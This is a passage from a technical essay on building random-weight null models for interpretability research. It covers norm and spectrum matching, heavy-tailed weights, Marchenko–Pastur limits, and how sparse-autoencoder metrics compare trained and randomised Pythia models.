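Starting weights that are the same size in every layer also balance the layers differently from trained weights. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared pretrained language models and found that the norms of the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs back into the network rise almost linearly with depth. In the initial checkpoint of a model like OPEN-1B, these matrices are the same size in late layers as in early ones. If a decomposition finds fewer important parts in the late layers of this checkpoint than in those of the trained model, the cause may be their smaller weights.

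Rescaling each initial tensor W₀ to the norm of the trained tensor W gives W′ = W₀·‖W‖/‖W₀‖, which is version (b) with the initial weights in place of G. This method gives only one draw per training run, and the draw is not independent of the trained network, because trained weights can still resemble their initial values.

Regenerating the initial weights from a published description can also give the wrong norm. Donaghy and colleagues truncated their Gaussian at two standard deviations. If 0.02 is the standard deviation before truncation, the standard deviation afterward is about 0.0176, and a 768×3072 matrix would start with a norm of 27.0, not 30.7.

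### Matching tensors, heads or columns

A null can match the norm of the whole network, of each tensor, or of smaller groups within a tensor. Matching only the norm of the whole network is too coarse. For example, if two matrices with the same number of entries have norms of 10 and 30, their combined norm is about 31.6, and resampling them together would give each a norm of about 22.4. This would erase the growth with depth described above, and that change alone could explain a gap between the trained network and the null.

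Matching the norm of each tensor avoids this problem and is a reasonable default, but it still evens out differences within a tensor. Suppose a query matrix contains six attention heads, five with a norm of 5 and one with a norm of 15. The whole matrix then has a norm of about 18.7. Resampling the matrix to that norm gives every head a norm of about 7.6, so the largest head no longer stands out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* avoided this by shuffling attention weights within each head.

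Matching norms per column or per row also preserves the strength of each neuron's connections, since a column or row in an MLP holds one neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits selected columns of language models' weight matrices, reports such matching well. It rescales its random control edits to match the real edits in both column norms and total norm, and discards any pair that differs by more than 2.5%. With version (a), about a third of columns with 768 entries would miss this tolerance by chance.

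Matching every column's norm also matches the total norm, because the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of the squared norms of its columns, but it doesn't match the row norms. To match both, a researcher can rescale rows and columns in turn until the norms settle. "Row" and "column" are ambiguous because some software stores one row per output and some stores the transpose, so it is safer to write "the outgoing weights of each neuron".

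Matching norms more finely does not make a null better for every purpose. Suppose few subcomponents are active at once because training made some heads much stronger than others. A null matched per tensor would show a gap from the trained network, but a null matched per head might not, because it keeps each head's norm.

When an analysis decomposes the product of two matrices, such as a head's value and output matrices, resampling the factors gives a different null from resampling the product. With a head width of 128, the product of a 768×128 matrix and a 128×768 matrix has a rank of at most 128. Filling the 768×768 product with random values almost always gives it a rank of 768, which no head of this width could produce. Resampling the factors keeps the rank limit but does not fix the norm of the product, so a researcher who wants to match that norm has to rescale the product afterwards.

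### Convolution kernels

A convolution layer in an image network slides small filters over its input, and its weights form a four-dimensional tensor (output channels × input channels × height × width). The Frobenius norm doesn't depend on how the entries are arranged, so it can be matched layer by layer without reshaping the tensor. Splitting the tensor into rank-one parts does require flattening it into a matrix first, usually with one row per output channel. The parts depend on how the tensor is flattened, so the trained network and the null draws must be flattened the same way.

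For version (c), researchers have to report whether they shuffled entries within each filter or across the whole layer. Shuffling within each filter keeps every filter's norm and destroys only its spatial pattern and the match between its weights and the input channels. In depthwise convolutions, each filter reads a single channel, so a 3×3 filter has just nine weights. With so few weights, version (a) would make many filters far too strong or too weak if the null is meant to match norms per filter.

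### Biases, normalisation gains and embeddings

Most of a network's parameters are in its large matrices, but small tensors such as biases and normalisation gains can also affect the result. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output. A normalisation gain is a learned number that multiplies one channel after the network has rescaled its activations to a standard size.

Version (b) is a bad choice for gains, which are typically positive. If the gains are all close to 1, mean-zero noise with the same norm would make about half of them negative and leave about a quarter with less than a third of their usual magnitude. Better options are to keep the trained gains, shuffle them or set them all to 1, each of which gives a different null.

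Researchers can also multiply the gains into the next matrix without changing the function, and some interpretability software does this automatically. For example, gains of 2 and 0.5 followed by weights of 1 and 4 compute 2x₁ + 2x₂, as do gains of 1 and 1 followed by weights of 2 and 2. But the weights have a norm of about 4.12 in the first case and 2.83 in the second. A null that matches this norm therefore depends on whether the researcher merged the gains first.

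Work on image networks shows how much these small tensors matter. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a convolution layer's input from its output, with trained weights and with random ones. They then copied single properties of the trained network onto the random weights. Copying only the scale and shift from batch normalisation, a common type of normalisation layer, removed 87% of the squared gap between trained and random weights in DenseNet121 and 67% in EfficientNet-B0. In the other networks with batch normalisation, it removed less than a third of the gap or widened it.

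The VGG16 trained on ImageNet has no batch normalisation, so Spiridonov and colleagues instead scaled each channel of the random weights to its trained norm and kept the trained biases. This didn't reduce the gap at all. These experiments used a reconstruction measure rather than a weight decomposition, but they show that a null that keeps the trained gains can give a very different result from one that resets them.

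Batch normalisation layers store the average and variance of each channel's activations, measured with the trained weights. These values are wrong for random weights, so Spiridonov and colleagues measured them again on training data for their random baseline. Normalisation layers in most language models don't have this problem because they compute their statistics afresh on each input.

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses one table to convert tokens to numbers and back. A script that resamples the input and output tables separately would untie them, which changes the architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the table, so the simplest null for their experiment leaves it unchanged and resamples the 24 decomposed matrices. A second null could resample the table once and use the new values for both input and output.

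### Seeds that others can reproduce

A decomposition experiment with a null uses at least two seeds. One generates the random weights, and another controls the decomposition, including its starting values and random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds on the same language model, so they varied only the decomposition seed. If both seeds change from one null draw to the next, the spread in results combines variation from both.

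A seed alone may not be enough to regenerate a null draw. Donaghy and colleagues report that the random numbers a given seed produces depend on the hardware, with different results on a CPU, on Nvidia's GPUs and on Apple's. Even on one Nvidia GPU, the numbers can depend on how the software divides the work. They solved this with a counter-based generator, which computes the random value at position i directly from the seed and i, so the order of computation doesn't affect the values.

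A simpler option is to publish the random weights. At four bytes per weight, the 24 matrices take up roughly 113 megabytes, so a hundred draws would need about 11 gigabytes. A group that can't store this much could generate the weights on an ordinary processor, state the exact software version, and publish a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each draw so that others can confirm they have the same weights.

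### Retraining and retuning on each draw

The subcomponents from the trained network do not add up to a null draw's weights, so every draw needs a new decomposition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this step in its test, which applies the whole interpretability method to each null model. *PhysSAE* (2026) did this for networks that solve physics equations, putting each null network through the same steps as the trained one and training a new sparse autoencoder for it. For VPD, each draw would also need a newly trained network to predict causal importance, because the existing one was trained on the original network's activations.

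Choosing the settings is harder, because a randomised network is in effect a new model. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. In their experience, three need the most work: the strength of the main penalty on causal importance, the learning rate, and the learning rate of the adversary that searches for damaging masks.

Reusing the settings chosen for the trained network is simple and leaves no room for biased choices, but it favours the trained network. If researchers spend weeks tuning VPD on a trained model and no time tuning it on the null draws, the null decompositions may look worse only because their settings fit badly. Tuning each draw by hand can introduce bias, since a researcher who expects a gap may stop looking for better settings too early.

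A fixed search avoids most of both problems. The researchers could choose a small grid of settings in advance, run all of it on the trained network and on every null draw, and select by the same written rule. For example, they could try the main penalty at half, one and two times its original strength, and compare L0 at equal reconstruction error. They should also check that no run uses up its supply of subcomponents. In the trained model, about a quarter of the subcomponents stayed alive. If nearly all of them stayed alive in a null draw, the limit on subcomponents might be holding down the count, and they would need to repeat the run with a higher limit.

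This comparison takes a lot of compute. A VPD run of 400,000 steps, with 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, processes about 13 billion tokens. Training the language model took about 52 billion. Ten null draws with three penalty strengths each would process about 390 billion tokens, more than seven times as many as the original training. A full comparison would take much less compute on a smaller model or a single layer. If researchers shorten the null runs to save compute, they need to shorten the run on the trained network by the same amount.

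### Reporting checklist

A report with the following details should let another group regenerate the null:

- The exact trained checkpoint, and whether any software merged the gains or otherwise changed the weights after loading it.
- A list of all tensors, with the treatment of each one: resampled, kept, shuffled or reset. This includes biases, gains, embeddings and stored batch-normalisation statistics.
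- Any tied tensors, and how the null kept them tied.
- The version used, (a), (b) or (c). For (a), the mean and variance; for (c), the set of positions within which entries could move and any restriction on signs.
- The groups whose norms the null matched, described by function (such as "the outgoing weights of each neuron").
- The largest relative difference between a trained norm and a null norm, and the tolerance for discarding a draw.
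- For convolutions, the order of the dimensions and how the researchers flattened the tensor. For products of matrices, whether they resampled the factors or the product.
- The number of draws, the seed for each, the rule for deriving a stream for each tensor, and the software version and hardware. Ideally, also the random weights or their checksums.
- The seeds for the decomposition, and whether they changed between draws.
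- Whether every draw got a new decomposition, with the number of training steps and the data.
- The settings tried on the trained network and on the null draws, the rule for choosing among them, and the results for all of them.
- Any draws or runs left out, with the reason.

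## What norm matching leaves out: singular values, heavy tails and output scale

A random matrix with the same Frobenius norm as the trained matrix can still be a poor baseline, because the two can differ in how strongly they stretch particular directions, how large their biggest entries are, and how large their outputs are on real inputs. A gap between a trained network and its norm-preserving nulls may come from any of these differences.

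### The singular values of pure noise

Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967, says that if the matrix is large, its singular values lie between

ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m).

Between these limits, the density of singular values at ν is

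P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πmσ²ν).

The entries don't have to be Gaussian. Any distribution with a finite variance gives the same density in a large enough matrix.

For a 768×3072 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, √m is about 27.7 and √n about 55.4, so the singular values lie between about 0.55 and 1.66. This range comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is exact only for infinitely large matrices. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) therefore corrects its threshold for finite size, based on how much the largest singular value of noise fluctuates. With the paper's settings, the correction raises the upper limit for this matrix by only about 0.1%, and every null draw has almost the same spectrum.

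A trained matrix with the same norm as the null can have very different singular values. The squared norm, about 944, is the sum of the squared singular values. If the largest singular value is 10, its direction holds 100/944, or about 10.6%, of the squared norm, compared with at most about 0.3% for any direction in the null.

Any method that rewards low rank will separate these two matrices. For example, the null's 77 largest singular components (a tenth of the total) capture about 20% of its squared norm, while the trained matrix's capture about 28% if it is otherwise like noise.

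An untrained matrix can beat the norm-preserving null just as clearly, so this gap doesn't show that the strong direction means anything. Adding a random rank-one matrix with a singular value of 10 to Gaussian noise, and shrinking the noise to keep the norm at 30.7, produces such a matrix.

### Spectrum-matched nulls

A spectrum-matched null removes this difference by keeping the trained singular values and randomising the directions:

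1. Compute the SVD of the trained matrix, W = USVᵀ. The columns of U are the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions, and S holds the singular values.
2. Fill two matrices of the same shapes as U and V with Gaussian noise.
3. Apply a QR decomposition to each, a standard routine that makes the columns perpendicular and gives them length 1. Flip the sign of any column whose diagonal entry in R is negative, so that all directions are equally likely.
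4. Multiply the pieces to get W′ = U_rand S V_randᵀ.
5. Check that the singular values of W′ match those of W.

A researcher can also randomise only one set of singular vectors. Keeping U and redrawing V preserves the matrix's output directions and the strength of each, so the comparison tests only its input directions.

This null can't test the largest singular value or any other statistic that depends only on singular values, such as the rank, the number of singular values above the Marchenko–Pastur limit, or the error of the best rank-k approximation. W and W′ always have the same values for these statistics, so a tie is not evidence against learning. L0 doesn't have this problem, because it also depends on the directions and on the network's inputs.

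Singular-value statistics are doubtful evidence of learned function. One popular statistic is α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values. Its advocates regard values between 2 and 6 as a sign of a well-trained layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 untrained layers and found that a small share of them fell in this range. They also re-randomised single layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, ten times each. Many layers ended up far outside the range, but the model performed almost as well as before. The correlation between α and performance was −0.04 in GPT-2 and −0.13 in GPT-2 Large.

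In another experiment, they fixed the singular values of small digit classifiers and trained only the singular vectors. Networks with α fixed at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 reached similar accuracy, about 90% for 18–20. Their ordinary networks reached 96.8%, so fixing the singular values lowered accuracy, but the choice of α made little difference.

*Diffract* reports a related result for language models that continued training on specialised text such as mathematics. Restoring the original singular values in the updated model left its quality unchanged, so the new learning was mostly in the singular vectors. Comparing only the singular values before and after this training would have missed most of that learning.

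### Why equal norms give different outputs

A layer with weights W turns an input x into the output y = Wx. The squared size of the output is ‖y‖² = xᵀWᵀWx, which is the same number as tr(WxxᵀWᵀ), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over inputs gives

E‖y‖² = tr(WΣWᵀ), with Σ = E[xxᵀ].

If the inputs have mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Writing W as its SVD, with singular values sᵢ and input directions vᵢ, turns this into

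E‖y‖² = s₁²(v₁ᵀΣv₁) + s₂²(v₂ᵀΣv₂) + …

The size of a weight matrix's output depends on a sum over its singular values, in which each squared singular value is multiplied by the amount the inputs vary along its direction. The squared Frobenius norm is the same sum without those multipliers, so it can't determine the size of the output.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 9 along one of these directions and 1 along the other. The mean squared output is 9×9 + 1×1 = 82 if the larger variance is along (1, 1), and 1×9 + 9×1 = 18 if it is along (1, −1).

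With random directions, every multiplier averages tr(Σ)/n, where n is the number of inputs, so the mean squared output averages ‖W‖²·tr(Σ)/n. In the example this is 10 × 10/2 = 50. The average is the same for rescaled Gaussian noise and for a spectrum-matched null, so matching the spectrum doesn't correct the output scale.

In a large matrix the difference can be much bigger. If all the input variance lay along the strongest direction of the 768×3072 matrix above, the trained outputs would typically be about 18 times as large as the null's. This is an extreme case, but trained matrices do line up with their inputs. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the input directions of transformer matrices with the principal directions of the activations entering them. In one BERT matrix, the input directions for unusually large and unusually small singular values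 both had a best match above 0.5 (1 means identical directions). For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match would be about 0.12. The match alone doesn't show whether the activations vary a lot or a little along those directions, so the trained output could be larger or smaller than the null's.

Even with matched norms, a null layer can produce smaller outputs than the trained one and get a lower L0 for that reason alone.

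One remedy is to multiply each null matrix W′ by √(tr(WΣWᵀ)/tr(W′Σ′W′ᵀ)), where Σ′ describes the null network's own inputs to that layer. The researcher has to work from the first layer to the last, because rescaling one layer changes the inputs to the next. The null's outputs then match the trained outputs in size, but its norm usually differs from the trained norm. A null that also matches the activation covariance may avoid this trade-off.

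The same formula applies to reconstruction errors. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses it to measure how much compressing a layer changes its outputs, replacing W with the difference between the original and compressed weights. In a decomposition, that difference is the remainder. Two remainders with equal norms can change the outputs by very different amounts, so "equal reconstruction error" should mean equal relative error in the outputs.

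### Heavy-tailed entries

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Gaussian resampling removes any heavy tail in the trained weights. In a 768×3072 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest of the 2.4 million resampled entries will be about 0.10, even if the trained matrix contained an entry of 2.

How heavy the tails are depends on the model and on how researchers measure them. *Learning from Students* (2024) fitted Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, to the weights of language models. The t-distributions fitted better than a Gaussian for OPT-1B and BLOOM-560M, but slightly worse for BLOOM-7B. *WaterSIC* (2026) found a nearly perfect Gaussian fit for the MLP, value and attention output matrices of Llama-2-7B. The weights' cumulative distribution differed from the Gaussian's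 by less than 1% in every layer.

That measure is almost blind to rare values, though. A thousand enormous entries in a 4096×4096 matrix would change the cumulative distribution by less than 0.01%. Counting extreme entries is more informative here. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, deleted every entry more than four standard deviations from zero in the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, 883,337 in all. Gaussian matrices of the same size would have about 34,000 such entries. (A table in the same paper lists only 49,133, but that number matches its count of large singular values, so the table is probably mislabelled.)

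Differences between heads probably explain part of this excess. Dewage and colleagues found that the extreme entries cluster in the rows of particular attention heads. If a head has larger weights throughout, a Gaussian null that matches norms per head would also have more extreme entries there.

The extreme entries that remain in a shuffled null can affect its spectrum. A single large entry acts as a rank-one matrix added to the noise. According to a formula that Nishikawa and colleagues use, a rank-one matrix stands out from the noise if its singular value exceeds σ(mn)^¼, which is about 0.78 in the example. An entry of 2 added to the noise in any position would produce a singular value of about 2.4, well above the limit of 1.66.

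Extreme entries can also stand out from the noise only because of their positions. Eight entries of 0.4 in the same row form a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 0.4 × √8, or about 1.13, which is large enough to stand out. A shuffle almost certainly moves them to different rows and columns, where each contributes a singular value of only 0.4, too small to distinguish from the noise.

| Null | A few huge entries | A strong direction spread over many entries |
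|---|---|---|
| Gaussian resampling | Removes them | Removes it |
| Shuffled entries | Keeps the values and any singular values they cause on their own | Removes it |
| Spectrum-matched | Keeps the singular values, but spreads them over all the entries | Keeps the singular value in a new direction |

The last row describes the reverse problem, in which a spectrum-matched null destroys heavy tails in the entries. Randomising both sets of singular vectors is equivalent to rotating the matrix at random, so each new entry combines a huge number of old ones. Babaoglu and colleagues use a related rotation to make weights more Gaussian before compressing them. Experiments on a heavy-tailed network therefore need both a shuffled null and a spectrum-matched one.

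Shuffled nulls can also contain more learned structure than researchers expect. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, trained a small classifier on 1,000 images of digits for up to 10 million steps. It learned to recognise new digits early in training, but its accuracy on them eventually collapsed. They shuffled each layer's weights 50 times at every saved checkpoint and compared the singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The shuffled first layer had no outliers at checkpoints before the collapse and nine at a checkpoint during it.

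*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) attributes outliers in a shuffled matrix's spectrum to the size of individual weights, because shuffling destroys every pattern in their positions. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) distinguishes these outliers from heavy-tailed spectra, which come from many weights acting together. Prakash and Martin also found many of these outliers in the language models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, so the issue extends beyond overtrained toy networks. Comparing the spectra of shuffled matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur limits takes little compute and shows whether a shuffled null is close to noise.

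### The spectra of trained transformers

One possible null uses the Marchenko–Pastur law, counting singular values inside its limits as noise and those outside as learning. *SETOL* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a few correlations among the weights create a few large singular values and leave the rest of the spectrum unchanged. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) reports that image classifiers came fairly close to this case. Most singular values and vectors looked random even after training, and only those at the top of the spectrum clearly deviated.

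Transformers match this pattern less closely. Staats and colleagues examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices had many singular values above the limit in all three models, while attention output matrices stayed much closer to the random prediction. Pythia's MLP matrices had outliers at both ends of the spectrum. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values in these matrices worsened the model's predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

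Small singular values can also become important later in training. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, while deleting them beforehand made little difference to the final result.

*Diffract* followed the spectra of OLMo 2 language models through training. The spectra matched the Marchenko–Pastur law at initialisation, and those of the attention heads in the 1-billion-parameter model had begun to develop a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens. From 100 billion tokens onwards, the spectra of these heads had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law describes well. The spectra of the MLP matrices stayed closer to a power-law tail.

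Matching the law doesn't show that a matrix contains nothing learned, either. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights, so everything it has learned looks like noise. They also trained image classifiers in a "lazy" regime, where the weights barely change. The spectrum of the layer they examined hardly changed, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

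Dewage and colleagues tested the split between signal and noise by deleting singular values from attention matrices. Deleting all those above their threshold in Mistral-7B reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Deleting an equal number of randomly chosen values below the threshold in LLaMA-2-7B reduced its score from 45.8% to 32.9%. This contrast is weaker evidence for the split than it appears, because the two experiments used different models and values above the threshold are larger by definition. The clearest result is from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where deleting 7,013 singular values below the threshold, which were supposed to be mostly noise, reduced the score from 66.0% to 25.4%.

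Dewage and colleagues' counts of large singular values also show why a formula can't replace running the analysis on random matrices. They estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix of pure noise, this gives only about a third of the true variance. If they then use that estimate in the standard formula for the upper limit on noise singular values, about 31% of the matrix's singular values exceed the limit and account for about 72% of its squared norm.

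| 4096×4096 matrix | Singular values above the threshold | Share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise (calculated) | about 1,290 | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 1,392 | 79% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 1,519 | 88% |

The trained matrices have more singular values above the threshold than noise does, but most of the count would be there without training. The count also depends on the matrix's shape. Dewage and colleagues report that LLaMA-3-8B has far fewer large singular values in its value matrices than in its query matrices (219 against 1,535), and they suggest that the value matrices encode information differently. But the value matrices are only 1024×4096. By the same calculation, noise of that shape would have about 135 values above the threshold, roughly a tenth as many as square noise, so shape alone could produce a drop of this size. Comparing value and key matrices is fairer because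 they have the same shape, and the key matrices have more large singular values (341). Dewage and colleagues recommend shuffled and randomly initialised controls for their analysis of extreme entries, and their singular-value counts need the same controls.

### Scoring several controls on the same gap

Norm, spectrum, directions and output statistics could all contribute to a gap between trained and random weights. Spiridonov and colleagues tried to measure these contributions in their October 2026 study of image networks. They studied activations rather than decomposing weights, but their scoring method would also work for L0.

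The score is R², the share of the variance in small patches of a layer's input that a linear decoder recovers from the layer's output. Each layer always received its inputs from the trained network, so randomising one layer did not affect the next.

The study covered 13 networks. Nine were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other four came from training two architectures on each of two smaller datasets. Each measurement used 40,000 patches to train the decoder and 8,000 to test it. The control results are averages over three seeds.

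On average, training lowered R² in 10 of the 13 networks. The average change ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one version of ResNet18. The individual properties had more consistent effects:

- Copying the trained singular values onto random directions lowered R² in all 13 networks.
- Copying the trained singular vectors raised it in 11 of the 13.
- Matching how often each channel is active lowered it in all 13.
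- Copying the scale and shift from batch normalisation lowered it in 9 of the 10 networks that have them.

The effects of singular vectors and singular values can cancel. In ResNet50, trained and random weights differed in R² by only 0.003 on average, but copying the singular vectors raised R² by 0.035 and copying the singular values lowered it by 0.021. A researcher who saw only the overall gap might conclude that training had barely changed the layers.

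The effect of the singular values came from the shape of the spectrum, not the norm. When Spiridonov and colleagues rescaled the spectrum-matched weights in three networks to the norm of the random weights, R² changed by at most 0.001. Matching only the norm in these layers would therefore have missed a property that matching the spectrum captures.

To score a control, they compared its distance from the trained network with that of plain random weights, summed over all layers l:

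share = 1 − Σₗ(R²_trained − R²_control)² / Σₗ(R²_trained − R²_random)²

A share of 1 means the control reproduces the trained network in every layer, 0 means it does no better than random weights, and a negative share means it does worse. A control counts as explaining the gap if its share is at least 0.5 and the root-mean-square gap between trained and random weights is at least 0.02. Spiridonov and colleagues set this rule before they looked at the results.

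The threshold is easier to meet than it sounds because the formula squares the gaps. A control that shrinks the gap in every layer by 30% passes, and one that halves every gap gets a share of 0.75. The shares for the nine ImageNet networks are below.

| Network | Root-mean-square gap | Singular values | Singular vectors | Channel activity | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.114 | 0.33 | 0.21 | **0.87** | – |
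| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 0.141 | 0.10 | 0.69 | **0.79** | – |
| DenseNet121 | 0.060 | 0.18 | −0.73 | 0.63 | **0.87** |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.057 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.51 | **0.67** |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.034 | −0.10 | **0.77** | −8.95 | −0.27 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ResNet18 | 0.055 | 0.17 | −0.59 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| VGG16 | 0.047 | 0.36 | −1.99 | −0.39 | – |
| ResNet50 | 0.035 | −0.49 | −2.59 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

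Bold marks the best control that passed. The singular-vector column comes from a version of that control with equal singular values. The spectrum-matched control never passed. No control passed in four of the nine networks, or in any of the four trained on the smaller datasets.

In three networks, two controls passed. Their shares add up to more than 1, so they can't be separate parts of the gap. Channel activity and batch normalisation probably overlap, since the shift in batch normalisation helps determine how often a channel is active.

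Spiridonov and colleagues scored eight candidates per network, including some combinations, which gives each network several chances to pass. They warn that a passing control should be read as "consistent with, and not as proof of, a mechanism". The same caution applies to weight decomposition. If a spectrum-matched null closed most of the gap in L0, the spectrum would be a plausible explanation, but another null might close just as much of the gap.

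The choice of test statistic can reverse the ranking of trained and random weights. In a separate test, Spiridonov and colleagues used simulated inputs modelled on four layers of ResNet18. They scaled four kinds of weights to equal output size and calculated exactly how much information about the input each output carried. In three of the layers, the trained weights carried less information than random weights at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261. But in two of those three, the input was easier to reconstruct from the trained weights' output than from the random weights' output when there was little noise. Reconstruction quality depends mostly on the high-variance directions, while the information measure also counts directions in which the inputs barely vary.

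## Which measurements separate trained networks from randomised ones

A comparison with a null model can detect learning only if the test statistic depends on what the network learned, and some popular measurements barely depend on it. The best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into latents. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Heap and colleagues computed the usual autoencoder measurements on trained and randomised language models.

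### Five versions of each Pythia model

The study covered five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained new autoencoders on five versions of each:

- The trained model.
- A resampled model, with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, including the embeddings. The noise had the mean and variance of the trained matrix.
- A resampled model that kept the trained embeddings.
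- The initial checkpoint, saved before training began.
- The noise control described earlier, with trained weights but no consistent token embeddings.

An autoencoder turns an activation vector into a long list of latent values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent. These autoencoders had 64 latents per activation dimension (262,144 for Pythia-6.9b) and kept only the 32 largest values at each position. L0, the number of nonzero latents, was therefore 32 in every version and could not separate trained networks from randomised ones.

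Reconstruction quality didn't separate the versions well. On measures such as explained variance, the randomised models were generally much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The two resampled versions were also closer to the trained model than the initial checkpoint was, most clearly in the larger models' L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values. The L1 norm is especially sensitive to scale because it doubles when every activation doubles, even though the same latents are active.

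The pattern was similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. The final experiments took about 435 hours on a single GPU, including 70 hours for each version of the largest model.

### Explanation scores

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random and had Llama-3.1-70B write an explanation of the text that activated each one. The same model was then given text with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

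For Pythia-6.9b, the paper lists individual results for two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers. The table shows the averages over these 16 latents for each version. Token entropy, in the last two columns, measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens.

| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Explanation score | Token entropy, layers 0–8 | Token entropy, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
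| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Resampled, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Resampled, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Initial checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The standard error of these average scores is about 0.03, so the first four are indistinguishable. The curves for the full samples of 100 latents overlap in the same way.

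From layer 12 onwards, the trained model's latents score slightly lower, averaging 0.81 against 0.87 to 0.90 for the three randomised versions. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a network has more learned structure.

The score is also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained deliberately weak autoencoders on Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time. These autoencoders had clearly worse reconstructions than the full-sized ones but similar explanation scores.

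### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of random networks were simpler than those of trained networks, and used token entropy to check. A latent's token entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given token. A latent that responds only to "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to many tokens has a high entropy. The listed values range from 0 to 0.74.

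This measure separates the trained model from the randomised ones only in the later layers. From layer 12 onwards, all ten of the trained model's listed latents have an entropy of at least 0.164, while none of the 30 from randomised models exceeds 0.156. In layers 0 to 8, the trained model's latents have no higher entropy than the others, presumably because they also respond mostly to individual tokens.

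High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, because the noise control has the highest entropy. Nobody can explain its latents, which respond to many tokens because the inputs are noise. Only the trained model has latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score. In the listed sample, four of its 16 latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, while none of the other 64 do. For example, one latent in layer 16, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96, responds to different house numbers in European addresses. A network has to use the surrounding text to distinguish a house number from other numbers.

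Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a rough proxy for how abstract a latent is. But a latent that responds to a dozen unrelated tokens would also have high entropy, which is another reason to report the two measures together.

### Loss recovered

Another common measurement is loss recovered, which tests whether an autoencoder preserves the information that a language model uses to predict text. It compares the model's loss L with two others: the loss after replacing the activations with their reconstructions, and the loss after replacing them with zeros. The share of the damage that remains is

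(L_reconstructed − L) / (L_zero − L),

and subtracting this from 1 gives the share recovered. With invented losses of 2.7 for the original model, 2.9 with reconstructions and 10.7 with zeros, the remaining damage is 0.2/8, or 2.5%, so the autoencoder recovers 97.5%.

The formula gives meaningless results on a random network, because the network predicts no better than guessing and replacing its activations hardly changes its loss. If the three losses were 10.95, 10.96 and 10.93, the remaining damage would be 0.01/(−0.02), or −50%, and the autoencoder would have recovered 150% of the loss. Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this measurement only for the trained model.

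Measuring the distance from each network's own output, as suggested earlier for VPD, fixes only part of the problem. The denominator, which is the change in output when the activations are zeroed, can still be tiny if the network gives nearly the same output whatever its activations are. Researchers should check that this change is substantial before dividing by it.

### Replies and earlier results

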